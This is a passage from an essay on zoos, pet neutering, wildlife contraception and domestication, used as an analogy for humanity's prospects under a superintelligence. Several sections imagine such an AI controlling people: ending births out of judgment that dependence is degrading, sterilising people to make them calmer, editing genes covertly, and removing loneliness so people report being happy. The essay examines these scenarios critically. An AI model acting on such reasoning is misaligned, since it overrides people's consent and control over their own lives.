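Captivity has saved some species. By 1982 only 22 California condors were left, and in 1987 biologists caught the last free one, which put the whole species, 27 birds, in captivity. Some conservationists had opposed capturing them. David Brower, the founder of Friends of the Earth, thought a condor without its habitat was hardly a condor, and would rather have let the species die out with dignity.

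Zoos took eggs from condor nests so that pairs would lay again, and keepers fed some chicks with hand puppets shaped like adult birds. Releases began in 1992. By the early 2020s there were more than 500 condors, and about 60% lived free. The free birds still need a lot of help, because they eat the remains of animals that hunters have shot and swallow fragments of lead bullets. Staff regularly recapture them to test their blood and treat them for lead poisoning.

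The Arabian oryx has a similar history. Hunters killed the last wild ones in 1972, but Phoenix Zoo in Arizona had started a herd in the 1960s, whose descendants helped restore the species. In Oman, where releases began in 1982, the wild herd reached about 450 before poaching and habitat loss cut it to 65 by 2007. The IUCN estimated in 2011 that about 1,000 oryx lived in the wild and 6,000 to 7,000 in captivity. The wild population now includes more than 1,200 mature animals.

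Animals can sometimes return to the wild even after years in captivity. Runwal (2026) reports in *Elephants can relearn how to live wild after years in captivity* that researchers followed 11 formerly captive elephants after their release and found that they behaved much like wild ones. Removing whatever drove the animals out of the wild is usually harder. Condors, for example, will need veterinary care for as long as hunters leave lead in carcasses.

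Such rescues involve only a small share of zoo animals. According to the University of Zurich, one group of European bison at a German zoo has supplied three animals for release in Azerbaijan and Romania. The zoo also fed a bull from the same group to a polar bear.

### Jamieson's case against zoos

The best-known philosophical attack on zoos is *Against Zoos* (1985), an essay by the American philosopher Dale Jamieson. He begins with a presumption against captivity, because it takes away an animal's liberty along with goods that depend on it, such as finding its own food and forming its own social groups. Anyone who thinks that animals matter morally at all should therefore want a strong justification for zoos. Jamieson considers four:

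- Amusement is too trivial to justify confining an animal.
- Education might be important enough, but he found little evidence that zoo visitors learn much, and films or lectures could teach them instead.
- Few zoos do serious research, and much of it is about how to keep animals in zoos.
- Preserving species is the best reason, but breeding produces unwanted surplus animals, and a species could be bred in large reserves without putting it on show.

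Jamieson also doubts that it is better to keep a few gorillas in a zoo than to let the species die out. A species cannot suffer from its own extinction, while the gorillas may suffer from captivity.

Zoos now mostly defend themselves as conservation centres. Threatened species make up 72% of those in EAZA's programmes, and two-thirds of the programmes still maintain an insurance population. The IUCN recommends conservation outside the natural habitat for more than 2,700 animal species. Zoos also receive over 700 million visits a year, and their defenders say that seeing a live elephant moves people to donate to protect wild ones.

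Zoo collections as a whole are less devoted to threatened species than the breeding programmes are. *Taking stock* (Crooks, 2026) found that in British zoos, animals of species that are not globally threatened outnumber those of threatened species by more than two to one. Visitors provide most of the income at most zoos, which gives managers a reason to keep large, popular animals. Zoos that fund conservation this way confine some animals to raise money for others. In *Individuals Matter*, Clay and Visseren-Hamakers (2022) interviewed people on both sides of the debate over zoos in the United States, France and South Korea, and concluded that those who defend zoos do not value individual animals apart from their species. The interviewees recommended one another, so they may not be typical, but Holst's reasons for killing Marius are consistent with this conclusion.

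The condor rescue supports both sides. It shows that captivity can save a species, and keepers did much of the breeding away from visitors, as Jamieson would have preferred. But the zoos that provided the staff and skills depended on visitors, and it is unclear who would have paid for them otherwise.

Jamieson's doubt about the gorillas applies to humans too. It counts against the LessWrong essayist's idea of restarting humanity from stored data, which would save the species but none of the people who had died. It does not contradict the AI company employee in Teslo's essay, who thought rule by an AI was better than everyone dying, because the people who would die matter as individuals, whatever happens to the species.

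## Neutering and contraception

Zoos that are reluctant to kill surplus animals often prevent births instead. Pet owners also prevent births, on a far larger scale and usually by surgery. According to *Desexing Dogs*, a research review by Urfer and Kaeberlein (2019), neutering is the most common operation vets perform on dogs, and about 64% of American dogs have had it.

### What the operation removes

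A vet neuters a male by removing the testes, and a female by removing the ovaries and, in North America, usually the womb too. The testes and ovaries make most of an animal's sex hormones, so the operation affects growth, behaviour and disease as well as fertility.

Vets could prevent litters without removing the hormones. A vasectomy cuts the tubes that carry sperm and leaves a dog's testosterone unchanged, and a similar operation on a female cuts the tubes that carry eggs from her ovaries. Few vets perform either operation. In Europe and Australia, many vets use an implant that shuts down a dog's sex hormones for months or years and then wears off.

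Vets and shelters promote neutering to prevent unwanted litters, protect the animal's health and reduce behaviour that owners dislike. A vasectomy would also prevent litters, but owners who choose to have the testicles removed usually expect one of the other benefits as well, or have never heard of the alternative.

### Did neutering empty the shelters?

In the early 1970s, most American shelters killed more than 90% of the animals they took in. *Dog Population & Dog Sheltering Trends in the United States of America* (Rowan and Kartal, 2018) reports a Humane Society of the United States estimate that shelters killed 13.5 million dogs and cats in 1973, about a fifth of the country's pets. WellBeing International's *U.S. Animal Shelter Demographics* gives another estimate for the 1970s of 23.4 million.

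According to the ASPCA's *U.S. Animal Shelter Statistics*, shelters and rescue groups took in 5.8 million dogs and cats in 2025, and shelters killed about 597,000 of them. That is about 96% fewer than the lower of the two 1970s estimates, even though Americans now keep about twice as many dogs.

Neutering spread during the same period. In Los Angeles, the neutered share of licensed dogs rose from 11% in 1971 to 50% within a few years. But other things changed too. About a quarter of American dogs roamed the streets in the early 1970s, and very few do now. Many cities began to charge higher licence fees for unneutered pets, and from about 2010 more people adopted dogs from shelters. Rowan and Kartal, who both worked for Humane Society organisations, suspect neutering played an important part but say the data cannot establish the cause.

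Local programmes offer a more direct test, and Urfer and Kaeberlein found that few of them had reduced the number of dogs in shelters. Cheap surgery in Utah, Alabama and several smaller areas increased the share of neutered dogs but did not change how many entered shelters. Programmes in New Hampshire and California helped with cats but not dogs. In Austin, Texas, however, free surgery slowed the rise in dogs entering shelters.

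One likely explanation is that people plan about two-thirds of American dog litters, so preventing accidental litters has a limited effect. Neutering works better on dogs that breed without human control. In Jaipur, India, a programme neutered an estimated 65% of the female street dogs between 1994 and 2002, and the street dog population fell by 28%.

Despite these local results, neutering probably reduced the killing nationally, especially of cats, though nobody knows by how much. Private vets performed about 11 million of the operations in 2005, five times as many as shelters and subsidised programmes, so a new local clinic added only a little to what vets were already doing.

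### Do neutered dogs live longer?

In *Reproductive Capability Is Associated with Lifespan and Cause of Death*, Hoffman, Creevy and Promislow (2013) examined the records of 70,574 dogs that had died at North American veterinary teaching hospitals between 1984 and 2004. Neutering was associated with a 13.8% longer life expectancy in males and 26.3% in females.

Among the roughly 40,000 dogs with a known cause of death, neutered dogs were also less likely to have died of infections or injuries and more likely to have died of cancer or immune disease. After allowing for age, the odds that cancer was the cause were about 50% higher for neutered dogs of both sexes. Intact males roam and fight more, which may explain some of the difference in deaths from injury.

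Owners decide which dogs to neuter, so the comparison may partly reflect differences between owners. People who pay for neutering may also pay for vaccinations and better food. Hoffman and colleagues thought wealth was unlikely to explain their result, because everyone in the study could afford a specialist hospital. This only reduces the problem, since owners with the same income can still differ in how closely they watch a dog's health.

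Timing also biases the comparison in favor of neutered dogs, because they must have lived long enough to have the surgery. A dog that dies at 18 months, before its owner has it neutered, counts as intact. Hoffman and colleagues did not know when the dogs had been neutered, though they excluded deaths in the first year.

The benefit looks much smaller in a broader group of dogs. Urfer and Kaeberlein cite data on 2.5 million dogs from a chain of ordinary American clinics:

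| | Median lifespan, intact | Median lifespan, neutered |
|---|---|---|
| Females | 13.77 years | 14.35 years |
| Males | 14.09 years | 14.15 years |

Neutered females lived about seven months longer than intact ones, and neutered males about three weeks longer. A gain for females is plausible because neutering prevents a dangerous womb infection, which had affected 19% of intact females by age ten in a Swedish study. But age at surgery may matter. *Exceptional longevity and potential determinants of successful ageing* reports that female Rottweilers that kept their ovaries for six to eight years were 3.2 times as likely to reach age 13 as those neutered in their first two years.

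Hoffman and colleagues also mention two studies in which castrated men lived longer than other men, one of Korean eunuchs and one of people with intellectual disabilities. A keeper that judged its care of humans only by how long they lived might take this as a reason to castrate men, though few people would.

### Joints and behaviour

Sex hormones help stop bone growth, so dogs neutered before puberty grow taller than intact ones. This may be why early surgery can harm the joints of some breeds. *Assisting Decision-Making on Age of Neutering for 35 Breeds of Dogs* (Hart, Hart and colleagues, 2020) used 15 years of records from a Californian veterinary hospital to compare how often hip disorders, elbow disorders and torn knee ligaments occurred in dogs neutered at different ages and in intact dogs of the same breed and sex.

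Among golden retrievers, Labradors and German shepherds, neutering in the first year was associated with two to four times the usual rate of joint disorders. Small breeds such as Chihuahuas and pugs had no increase, and neither did two giant breeds, Great Danes and Irish wolfhounds. The researchers concluded that, for most breeds, owners could neuter at any age without raising the risk of the joint disorders or cancers studied. They made many comparisons, so some of the results for individual breeds may be due to chance. *Assisting decision-making on age of neutering for German Short/Wirehaired Pointer, Mastiff, Newfoundland* (Hart, Thigpen and colleagues, 2024) covers five more breeds and again describes higher joint risks for some larger breeds, and for mixed-breed dogs over 20 kg.

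According to *Dog Neuter, Yes or No?* (Arroube and Pereira, 2025), American shelters often neuter puppies at six to eight weeks, and about 32 states require shelters to have adopted dogs or cats neutered. A rule made to protect the population can therefore do the most harm to a large puppy that would have been better off neutered later.

Neutering has mixed effects on behaviour. In a 1976 study, castration reduced roaming in 90% of male dogs and also reduced fighting, mounting and marking in the house. More recent studies, which tend to have larger samples and better questionnaires, more often report that neutered dogs are fearful or anxious. But owners may neuter dogs because the dogs already behave badly, and shelter dogs are more likely both to be neutered and to have had a hard start in life. Either could make neutering look worse for behaviour than it is.

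### Why Norway rarely neuters dogs

Norway banned the neutering of dogs in 1974, except for certain established medical conditions, according to Veterinary Practice. Its current law, the *Norwegian Animal Welfare Act*, is slightly looser. In the Animal Legal & Historical Center's English text, the act forbids removing body parts without a good reason based on the animal's health, but allows castration when it is "necessary for animal welfare reasons, or other specific reasons". It also recognises that animals have value regardless of their use to people.

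More than a decade ago, Torunn Knævelsrud, who headed the Norwegian Food Safety Authority's animal welfare section, said in Science Norway's *Should dogs be neutered?* that neutering could never replace proper training. She also said that the risk of a womb infection or mammary tumour did not justify operating on a healthy female dog. The authority treated cats differently because they wander freely and produce homeless kittens, and it thought that keeping them all indoors would also harm them.

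Some Norwegian vets disagreed. Therese Bienek, who had trained and worked in the United States, said she had never stitched so many bite wounds on dogs as since returning to Norway. She also saw many mammary tumours. She wanted owners and vets to decide whether to neuter a dog.

Knævelsrud said Norway could manage without routine neutering because it had no stray dogs. This suggests that Norwegian owners prevent litters mainly by controlling where their dogs go. Norwegian dogs usually keep their testes or ovaries but still do not choose when to mate.

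### Vaccines for wild horses and elephants

Wildlife managers cannot easily operate on a whole herd, so for wild horses in the United States they often use a contraceptive vaccine called PZP, made from the protein coat of pig eggs. They inject a mare with it by dart, and her immune system makes antibodies that also attach to the coat of her own eggs and block sperm. She usually needs regular boosters.

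A mare given a contraceptive vaccine still has working ovaries, so she keeps coming into season. An untreated mare normally becomes pregnant and stops, but a treated one may go on attracting stallions into the autumn. Wild horses live in small bands, usually with one stallion, and biologists on Shackleford Banks, an island off North Carolina, found that treated mares changed bands more often. On Assateague Island, further north, treated mares have lived longer, probably because they are spared the strain of pregnancy and nursing.

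Some South African reserves give the same vaccine to elephants. A wild female normally spends almost two years pregnant and then several more nursing, so she rarely comes into season. A vaccinated female that doesn't conceive comes into season every few months, and bulls court her each time. Her family also has fewer calves to raise. Studies at Makalali, a private reserve, found little change in where the herds went or how they behaved. An earlier trial in Kruger used a hormone implant that kept females in season continuously. Bulls harassed them, and the researchers stopped the trial.

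Other vaccines and drugs shut down the hormones, which suppresses sexual behaviour instead of prolonging it. *Beyond Castration and Culling* (Palmer, Pedersen and Sandøe, 2018) examines the ethics of controlling animals' sexual behaviour and reproduction in this way. No method so far prevents births without changing the animal's social life, so managers have to choose which change to impose. Even so, a mare that changes bands loses much less than an elephant shot in a cull.

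### Is routine neutering justified?

The American Veterinary Medical Association promotes neutering for cats and dogs that their owners do not intend to breed. Some European veterinary associations prefer to decide case by case, especially for dogs, when unwanted litters are not a concern. In *Inconvenient Desires*, Palmer, Corr and Sandøe (2012) conclude that people probably should not routinely neuter companion animals.

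The case for their conclusion is strongest for a male dog whose owner keeps him on a lead or behind a fence. He is unlikely to father unwanted puppies, and the evidence that neutering would lengthen his life is weak. The remaining benefit is mostly that he will be easier to live with. That may help him too, if it means more freedom on walks, but he loses healthy organs and the desires that go with them. Someone who thinks animals have rights would want a better reason than convenience, and even a person who counts only consequences might refuse the operation for this dog while accepting it for a female cat that roams outdoors.

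In *Complete bollocks*, Badman-King (2018) argues against Palmer and colleagues, drawing partly on fieldwork in Romania, where many people resist neutering and towns have to manage stray dogs. Deciding case by case whether to neuter works only if owners judge well and keep control of their animals. Where many do not, routine neutering may prevent more suffering, even though it is wrong for some of the animals.

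### Francione's case for ending domestication

The American legal scholar Gary Francione would neuter far more animals, for a different reason. He is the best-known advocate of abolitionism, the view that people should stop using animals altogether. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Animals have a right not to be property.
2. Kinder treatment does not satisfy this right, because the owner still decides what the animal's interests are worth.
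3. Ending ownership would not solve the problem either. Domesticated animals would still depend on people for nearly everything, and people bred them to be that way.
4. So people should care for the domesticated animals that already exist, but bring no more into existence.

Sterilisation is the means to this end. Abolitionists regard it as less than ideal but acceptable, according to Faunalytics' *Exploring The Ethics Of Spay And Neuter*. This position is awkward for a theory of rights, because sterilisation overrides what a dog would do with its body for the sake of a goal the dog cannot share. Francione can answer that a dog cannot consent to any arrangement, and that breeding more dogs would create more animals in the same position. His answer depends on the third step. If a dependent life can be good and free enough, there is no need to end that way of life. The philosophers Sue Donaldson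 and Will Kymlicka argue that people should instead treat companion animals as co-citizens, as Palmer (2013) explains in *Companion Cats as Co-Citizens?*.

Francione's argument is alarming when applied to humans under a superintelligence because an AI could act on it without cruelty or indifference. It could decide that permanent dependence on AI was degrading, take good care of everyone already alive and prevent any more births. Humanity would end within about a century. The argument would fit poorly if people could recover their independence, because the obvious remedy would then be to give it back.

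### Which reasons depend on animals being unable to plan

All five reasons for control can lead an owner to neuter a pet. They would not all survive if the animal could plan its own breeding:

| Reason for control | Why owners neuter | If the animal could plan its own breeding |
|---|---|---|
| Scarcity | There are too few homes for puppies and kittens. | Most of this reason would disappear. |
| Ignorance | Owners cannot ask a dog whether it wants puppies, or tell when it will try to mate. | It would disappear if the animal could also explain its plans. |
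| Danger to others | Street dogs bite people and spread rabies. | There would be fewer strays, but hormones would still affect aggression. |
| Protection of the animal | Intact females risk womb infections and mammary tumours. | The risks would remain, but the animal might be able to weigh them itself. |
| Taste or convenience | Owners dislike mounting, marking and roaming. | Nothing would change. |

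People can plan how many children they have, and in most rich countries they now have too few to replace themselves, even though no one forces them to have fewer. A superintelligence would therefore have little need to sterilise people to prevent overcrowding. But it might still do so to protect their health or make them calmer, since those reasons don't depend on the birth rate.

The ability to plan also protects people only if those in power respect their plans. In the twentieth century, several American states sterilised people whom officials judged unfit to be parents, and in the mid-1970s the Indian government pressed millions of men into having vasectomies. Many of these people were capable of deciding for themselves how many children to have.

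## Domestication and selective breeding

When owners neuter the dogs that bite and breed from the dogs that don't, the next generation is a little gentler, even if nobody planned it. Over many generations, such choices lead to domestication, which is genetic change in a population that lives with humans and breeds under their influence. A domesticated animal inherits its ease around people, unlike a tamed one. Someone can tame a wolf by raising it from a pup, but its pups will be born wild.

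Breeding can change what an animal wants as well as what it can do, so a keeper may end up with an animal that hardly needs fences or surgery to restrict it.

### How wolves became dogs

Dogs were the first domestic animals, preceding sheep and goats by thousands of years. Genetic estimates put their split from wolves between about 20,000 and 40,000 years ago, according to *Living Technology*. *Dogs were widely distributed across western Eurasia during the Palaeolithic* (Marsh, Scarsbrook and colleagues, 2026) reports that the oldest animal confirmed as a dog by DNA died about 15,800 years ago in what is now Turkey. Several older skeletons that researchers had taken for early dogs, including a Belgian one from about 34,000 years ago, turned out to be wolves.

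Bergström, Furtwängler and colleagues (2026), in *Genomic history of early dogs in Europe*, found that a 14,200-year-old dog from Switzerland shares ancestry with later dogs around the world, so Europe's early dogs did not come from an entirely separate domestication. Dogs seem to descend from at least two wolf populations. Nobody knows where in Eurasia domestication happened or which people were involved.

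There are two main accounts of how dog domestication began. In one, wolves started the process themselves. Bolder wolves came close to hunters' camps to eat scraps, and they survived better and left more pups than timid ones. People later noticed that these animals made good guards and hunting partners, and favoured the useful ones. In the other, people took wolf pups from their dens and raised them as pets.

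Serpell (2021) argues for the second account in *Commensalism or Cross-Species Adoption?*. Europe had on average fewer than 30,000 people at the height of the last Ice Age, and he doubts that they left enough waste to support a population of wolves, each needing about 3 kg of food a day to breed successfully. Recent hunter-gatherers also take care not to waste meat or leave it for scavengers. Wolves that have merely lost their fear of people are dangerous. In a Canadian park, four wolves that had been taking food from campers attacked people five times between 1987 and 2000. A wolf raised by people from an early age, however, bonds with them and seeks their company.

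The adoption account has problems too. There is little archaeological evidence that people kept pets at the time, and feeding wolves would have required spare food. *Excess protein enabled dog domestication during severe Ice Age winters* suggests that hunters had enough, because people can digest only a limited amount of lean meat and could have given the rest to wolves. *The human-initiated model of wolf domestication* points to Aboriginal Australians, who raised dingo pups taken from the wild. But many of those dingoes went back to the bush to breed, and dingoes stayed wild. Raising pups changes a species only if the friendly animals also breed mainly with each other.

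Critics of the scavenging account have also argued that natural selection could not have turned wolves into dogs quickly enough. *Rapid evolution of prehistoric dogs from wolves by natural and sexual selection* (Elzinga, Kulwicki and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a computer simulation. Each animal had a score from 0 to 1 for its tolerance of humans. Tolerant animals competed better for human scraps, intolerant ones for wild food, and any that got neither starved. The researchers simulated 15,000 years of evolution and concluded that lack of time does not rule out the scavenging account. The model assumes that humans supplied some food, so it does not answer Serpell's objection about the scraps.

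This dispute affects Jones's story of the wolves and the campfire. If Serpell is right, people carried the first dogs to the campfire as pups, so the dogs did not choose to sit there. Elzinga and colleagues add that if people did adopt wolf pups, they probably killed the ones that did not settle.

Some of these early keepers evidently cared about their animals. At Bonn-Oberkassel in Germany, people buried a probable dog with two humans more than 14,000 years ago. Marsh and colleagues note that the animal had survived illness that would have killed it without prolonged nursing.

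Dogs also changed in ways that nobody chose. Unlike wolves, many now carry extra copies of a gene for digesting starch. According to *Dogs and Human Evolution* (2026), Bronze Age dogs in Italy did not yet have the extra copies, but their gut bacteria were already breaking down starch for them.

### Belyaev's foxes

The Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev tried to recreate domestication deliberately. In 1959, in Siberia, he began breeding silver foxes for friendliness towards people and nothing else. Lyudmila Trut, who ran the experiment for decades, described it in American Scientist in 1999:

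1. The team began with 30 males and 100 females, mostly from a fur farm in Estonia.
2. Once a month, from the age of one month to six or seven months, an experimenter offered each pup food while trying to stroke it.
3. The team then graded the foxes. The lowest class fled or bit. The highest, which the team called the "elite", sought people out, whimpered for attention and licked them.
4. Only the friendliest foxes bred, usually no more than about 5% of the males and 20% of the females.

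The team did not train the foxes and limited their contact with people, so that friendliness would reflect their genes more than their upbringing. The share of elite pups rose from 18% in the tenth generation to 35% in the twentieth, and to 70% to 80% by the late 1990s. After 12 generations, stress hormone levels in the foxes' blood were little more than half those of unselected farm foxes.

Some of the foxes also looked different. The table shows how common certain traits were, using Trut's figures:

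| Trait | Foxes bred for friendliness | Unselected farm foxes |
|---|---|---|
| White star on the face | 12.4% | 0.71% |
| Tail rolled in a circle | 9.4% | 0.83% |
| Short tail | 0.14% | 0.002% |
| Floppy ears | 0.23% | 0.17% |

Biologists had long noticed that many domestic animals share traits such as floppy ears and white patches, a pattern they call the domestication syndrome. The foxes seemed to show that selecting for tameness alone produces it. One proposed mechanism involves neural crest cells, embryonic cells that help form pigment, cartilage and the adrenal glands, which make stress hormones. An animal with fewer or less active neural crest cells could be calmer and have white patches and softer ears.

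Kathryn Lord and colleagues disputed this in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (2020). Belyaev's foxes descended from fur-farm stock in eastern Canada rather than coming straight from the wild. Breeders there had been selecting foxes since the late nineteenth century, and photographs from those farms show tame foxes with white patches decades before the experiment. Lord and colleagues also argued that no domestic species has clearly been shown to have the whole syndrome. The archaeologist Melinda Zeder replied in *Straw Foxes*, a title implying that they had attacked a caricature.

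Lord's history does not explain why the white star was about 17 times as common in the friendly line as in other farm foxes. Selection for tameness may not have caused the difference, because breeding from a few animals can make a rare trait common by chance. Floppy ears, the most famous trait, were rare in both groups. The evidence that selection changed the foxes' behaviour is much stronger, because the selected and unselected foxes had the same farm background.

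The experiment probably makes domestication look faster than it would be with wild animals, because the starting foxes had already lived on farms for generations. Ten generations of foxes took little more than ten years, but ten human generations would take about 250. A keeper copying Belyaev would also have to stop most people from having children. *Are we the Wolves now?*, an essay on LessWrong, suggests that a superintelligence could avoid the wait by editing genes directly, perhaps introducing the changes gradually as a way to prevent disease.

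### Smaller brains

Many domestic animals have smaller brains than their wild relatives. *AI驯化人，是不是人驯化狗的下一集？* ("Is AI Domesticating Humans the Next Episode of Humans Domesticating Dogs?", 2026), an article on the Chinese business and technology site Huxiu, puts the reduction at 33.6% for pigs, nearly 30% for dogs and more than 23% for cats. The article's explanation is that brains use a lot of energy, so an animal can manage with a smaller one when someone else provides its food and safety. It suggests that the same may happen to people who hand their thinking to AI.

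The reductions are real, but it is unclear what they mean. The wolves that gave rise to dogs are extinct, so researchers compare dogs with modern wolves. They also adjust for body size, since small animals have small brains. In a 2023 study of 159 dog breeds, László Zsolt Garamszegi and colleagues found that dogs have brains about a quarter smaller than wolves of the same weight. But modern breeds, which are genetically furthest from wolves, had relatively larger brains than older breeds, the opposite of what we would expect if a sheltered life steadily shrank the brain.

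The foxes also complicate the idea that domestication shrinks brains. Erin Hecht and colleagues scanned the foxes' brains and reported in 2021 that both the friendly foxes and a separate line the Siberian team had bred for aggression had more grey matter in several regions than ordinary farm foxes. Cattle, however, provide some evidence for the idea. In *Intensive human contact correlates with smaller brains* (2021), Ana Balcarcel and colleagues found that dairy breeds, which people handle constantly, have smaller brains than bulls bred for fighting.

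A smaller brain may also be enough for a different life. Dogs follow a pointing finger more readily than wolves do, but are worse at some problems they have to solve alone. The comparison with humans is weaker still. Huxiu says the average human brain has shrunk from 1,500 to 1,350 millilitres over the past 20,000 to 30,000 years, but researchers disagree about the size and timing of any decline, and part of it may reflect smaller bodies. Such a change would also be far too slow to show what AI is doing to people now.

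### Breeding for looks

Most modern dog breeds took shape in the past 200 years, when breeders began judging dogs at shows by their appearance. Bulldogs, French bulldogs and pugs have flat faces because people find them appealing. Their skulls are shorter, but the soft tissue inside has not shrunk to match, so it crowds the airway. In a 2021 study of British veterinary records, Dan O'Neill and colleagues found that French bulldogs had about 42 times other dogs' odds of narrowed nostrils and 31 times their odds of obstructed breathing. Vets deliver more than 80% of bulldog and French bulldog litters in Britain by Caesarean section, according to a 2010 survey, because the pups' heads are too big for their mothers' pelvises.

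Two British studies have measured how long dog breeds live. Kendy Teng and colleagues (2022) used about 30,000 deaths in veterinary records to build life tables, which show a dog's remaining life expectancy at each age. Kirsten McMillan and colleagues at the charity Dogs Trust (2024) used records of nearly 585,000 dogs, about half of them still alive.

| | Teng: life expectancy at birth (years) | McMillan: median lifespan (years) |
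|---|---|---|
| Jack Russell terrier | 12.7 | 13.3 |
| Labrador | 11.8 | 13.1 |
| Pug | 7.7 | 11.6 |
| English bulldog | 7.4 | 9.8 |
| French bulldog | 4.5 | 9.8 |

The French bulldog figures differ because Teng and colleagues counted only deaths, while McMillan and colleagues also included living dogs. The breed had recently become very popular, so most French bulldogs were young, and those that had already died had died young. Counting only deaths therefore makes the breed look much shorter-lived than it is. McMillan and colleagues' 9.8 years is the better estimate, but it is still almost three years below the median of 12.5 for all dogs.

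Pure breeding harms dogs when breeders select for particular shapes. Even so, purebred dogs in McMillan's data lived slightly longer than crossbreeds, with median lifespans of 12.7 and 12.0 years.

The owners of these dogs are often devoted to them, so flat faces are a clear example of harm from a caring keeper's taste. Owners may not notice the harm. In a small 2012 survey by Rowena Packer and colleagues, 58% of people whose dogs had signs of obstructed breathing said their dog did not have a breathing problem, and many thought snorting was normal for the breed. Governments sometimes intervene. In 2023, Norway's Supreme Court ruled that breeding Cavalier King Charles spaniels, which are prone to serious heart and brain disorders, violated the animal welfare law.

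### Did dogs do well out of their superintelligence?

In 2026 a social media post used dogs to argue that humans might do well under superintelligence. Huxiu quotes it in Chinese without naming its author. The post says that dogs stumbled on their own equivalent of superintelligence 20,000 years ago and now live among marvels they cannot understand, while beings whose thoughts they cannot follow meet their every need. It adds that there are about a billion dogs, that most are fairly happy and that almost none have to work.

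The date and the number of dogs are both reasonable, though the date is uncertain by many thousands of years. Jessica Pierce, a bioethicist quoted in *The Posthuman Dog* (2021), also estimates that there are about a billion dogs, but she adds that only about 20% live as pets in the way people in rich countries imagine. The other 80% range freely and include village, street and feral dogs. Some have owners who let them roam, but most find much of their own food.

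So the claim that keepers meet a dog's every need applies to perhaps 200 million dogs. Even if all of them were happy, another 300 million free-ranging dogs would have to be happy for most dogs to be happy.

Serpell writes that so many free-ranging dogs die, both adults and pups, that many populations can barely sustain themselves without new dogs from homes. Manabi Paul and colleagues (2016) followed 364 pups born to street dogs in West Bengal, India, and found that about 81% died before they were seven months old. People caused or contributed to 63% of the deaths, for example by running pups over, poisoning them or taking them away from their mothers. One Indian region cannot represent the world, but the study shows why the count of a billion living dogs is misleading, since it leaves out the pups that died.

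Pet dogs have problems too. When Milla Salonen and colleagues (2020) surveyed the owners of 13,700 Finnish pet dogs, 72.5% reported at least one serious behaviour problem, most often fear of noises. These dogs may still be happy overall, since a dog can hate fireworks and enjoy most of its life. In *Against Dog Ownership*, Lakeman (2020) describes looking after a relative's cockapoo that cried, refused food and slept most of the day while its owner was away. One dog is weak evidence about the rest, but this case illustrates how much a pet's happiness can depend on one person.

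Most pets do not work, though police, farms and armies still use dogs. *Colossal & Co. at it again* (Coyne, 2026) points out that some military dogs die in service they did not choose. Klee's *the place of humans in machine society* illustrates a drawback of idleness with Jasper, a pet dog in a house where the doorknobs are made for human hands and the food is in containers he cannot open. He contributes nothing productive, and becoming cleverer or stronger would not change his place in the house.

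The post also leaves out the animals that fared badly, most obviously wolves. Perhaps 200,000 to 250,000 remain, so dogs outnumber them by about 4,000 to one. People have wiped them out across about a third of their former range, largely by deliberate killing. Wolves did give people reasons to fear them, and Serpell cites French archives that record more than 3,000 fatal attacks between the fifteenth and twentieth centuries. The post leaves out unwanted dogs too, including those that shelters still kill and those that people killed over the centuries for being too aggressive or surplus.

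Marginal Revolution's *The canine model of AGI* (2023), which casts chatbots as the dogs and humans as their keepers, argues that domestication was a good bargain for dogs in evolutionary terms. Dogs that cooperated with people had more descendants, even though people spayed many of them and put down the nastier ones. The same is true of livestock, but their large numbers have not given them good lives.

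The horses in Yudkowsky's example were useful to people, but that did not protect them once cars arrived. According to Huxiu, the number of working horses and mules in the United States fell from more than 26 million in 1915 to about 3 million in 1960. People went on keeping dogs partly because they liked their company. The viral post therefore depends on the same assumption as Wozniak's remark about his dog, that a superintelligence would be fond of humans.

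### Contentment and adaptive preference

Breeders chose dogs for being content with people. Even if every dog were a well-kept, contented pet, this would not prove that domestication had been good for dogs, though most people would take it as proof.

In philosophy, an adaptive preference is a liking for one's situation that exists because one was shaped, or has learned, to accept it. The philosopher Jon Elster made the idea well known in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox that decides the grapes it cannot reach are sour. The economist Amartya Sen used a 1944 survey near Calcutta, taken the year after a famine, to show that such preferences can hide hardship. In the survey, 48.5% of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, but only 2.5% of widows did. Sen thought the widows were no healthier, and had learned to expect so little that they did not complain.

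Contentment is evidence that an arrangement is good only if it would be less likely under a bad one. If the arrangement was equally likely to be good or bad to begin with, the chance that it is good, given that the animal is content, is:

P(good | content) = P(content | good) / [P(content | good) + P(content | bad)]

Imagine a wild animal that would be content in 80% of good arrangements and 20% of bad ones. If it is content, the chance that its arrangement is good rises from 50% to 80%. Now imagine an animal bred so that it would be content in 95% of good arrangements and 90% of bad ones. Its contentment raises the chance only to about 51%. (These numbers are invented to show the principle.)

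Learned acceptance can sometimes be undone. A person who has got used to dirty water may start to object on discovering that others have clean water. But a being bred to accept its conditions may not object even after learning that others have better ones.

Keepers also judge contentment by appearance and behaviour, so breeding may favour animals that look happy over animals that are happy. A pug's flat face can look like a smile while the dog is struggling to breathe. Belyaev's foxes probably did feel calmer, since their stress hormones fell along with their fear, and that is stronger evidence than tail-wagging alone.

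Someone who believes that only pleasure matters can still object to part of this argument, because if a fox truly feels calm, its calm is good for it, whatever caused it. On this view, adaptive preference is a problem only when a being's choices or complaints are used to measure how it feels. On other views, a good life also includes things such as knowledge, friendship and using one's abilities, which a being can lack and still feel content.

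### Humans without loneliness

Yudkowsky and Soares's scenario of an AI that breeds humans who don't feel lonely raises the same problem. Loneliness is painful, but it also pushes people to call a friend or look for a partner. Suppose a superintelligence kept people in separate, comfortable homes and noticed that many were lonely. It could bring them together, or it could remove the feeling. If it removed the feeling, people would still live apart, but nobody would complain, and they would report being very happy in a survey.

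Vets already do something like this to dogs. Many dogs become distressed when their owners leave for work, and in 2007 the US Food and Drug Administration approved a form of fluoxetine, the drug in Prozac, to treat this. Vets use the drug alongside training, and it can spare a dog distress while also making it easier for the owner to leave the dog alone.

The philosopher Paul Thompson discussed a more extreme case in 2008. Some hens are born blind because of a genetic mutation, and they appear to suffer less than sighted hens in crowded cages. If the cages stay, breeding blind hens might reduce suffering. Most people find the idea repugnant anyway, partly because the farmer could have given the hens more space.

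There are serious arguments that selective breeding need not harm those it produces. A dog is not a damaged wolf, and releasing a pug into a forest would not restore anything to it. The British philosopher Derek Parfit pointed out that some choices determine who will exist. If an AI's breeding programme led to different people being born, they could not say it had made them worse off, because without it they would never have lived. Some changes would also be plainly good for anyone. *Are we the Wolves now?* asks whether a future in which people had no genetic diseases and felt a fraction of our suffering would be bad, and finds the charge that this would reduce them to pets harder to defend with logic than with emotion.

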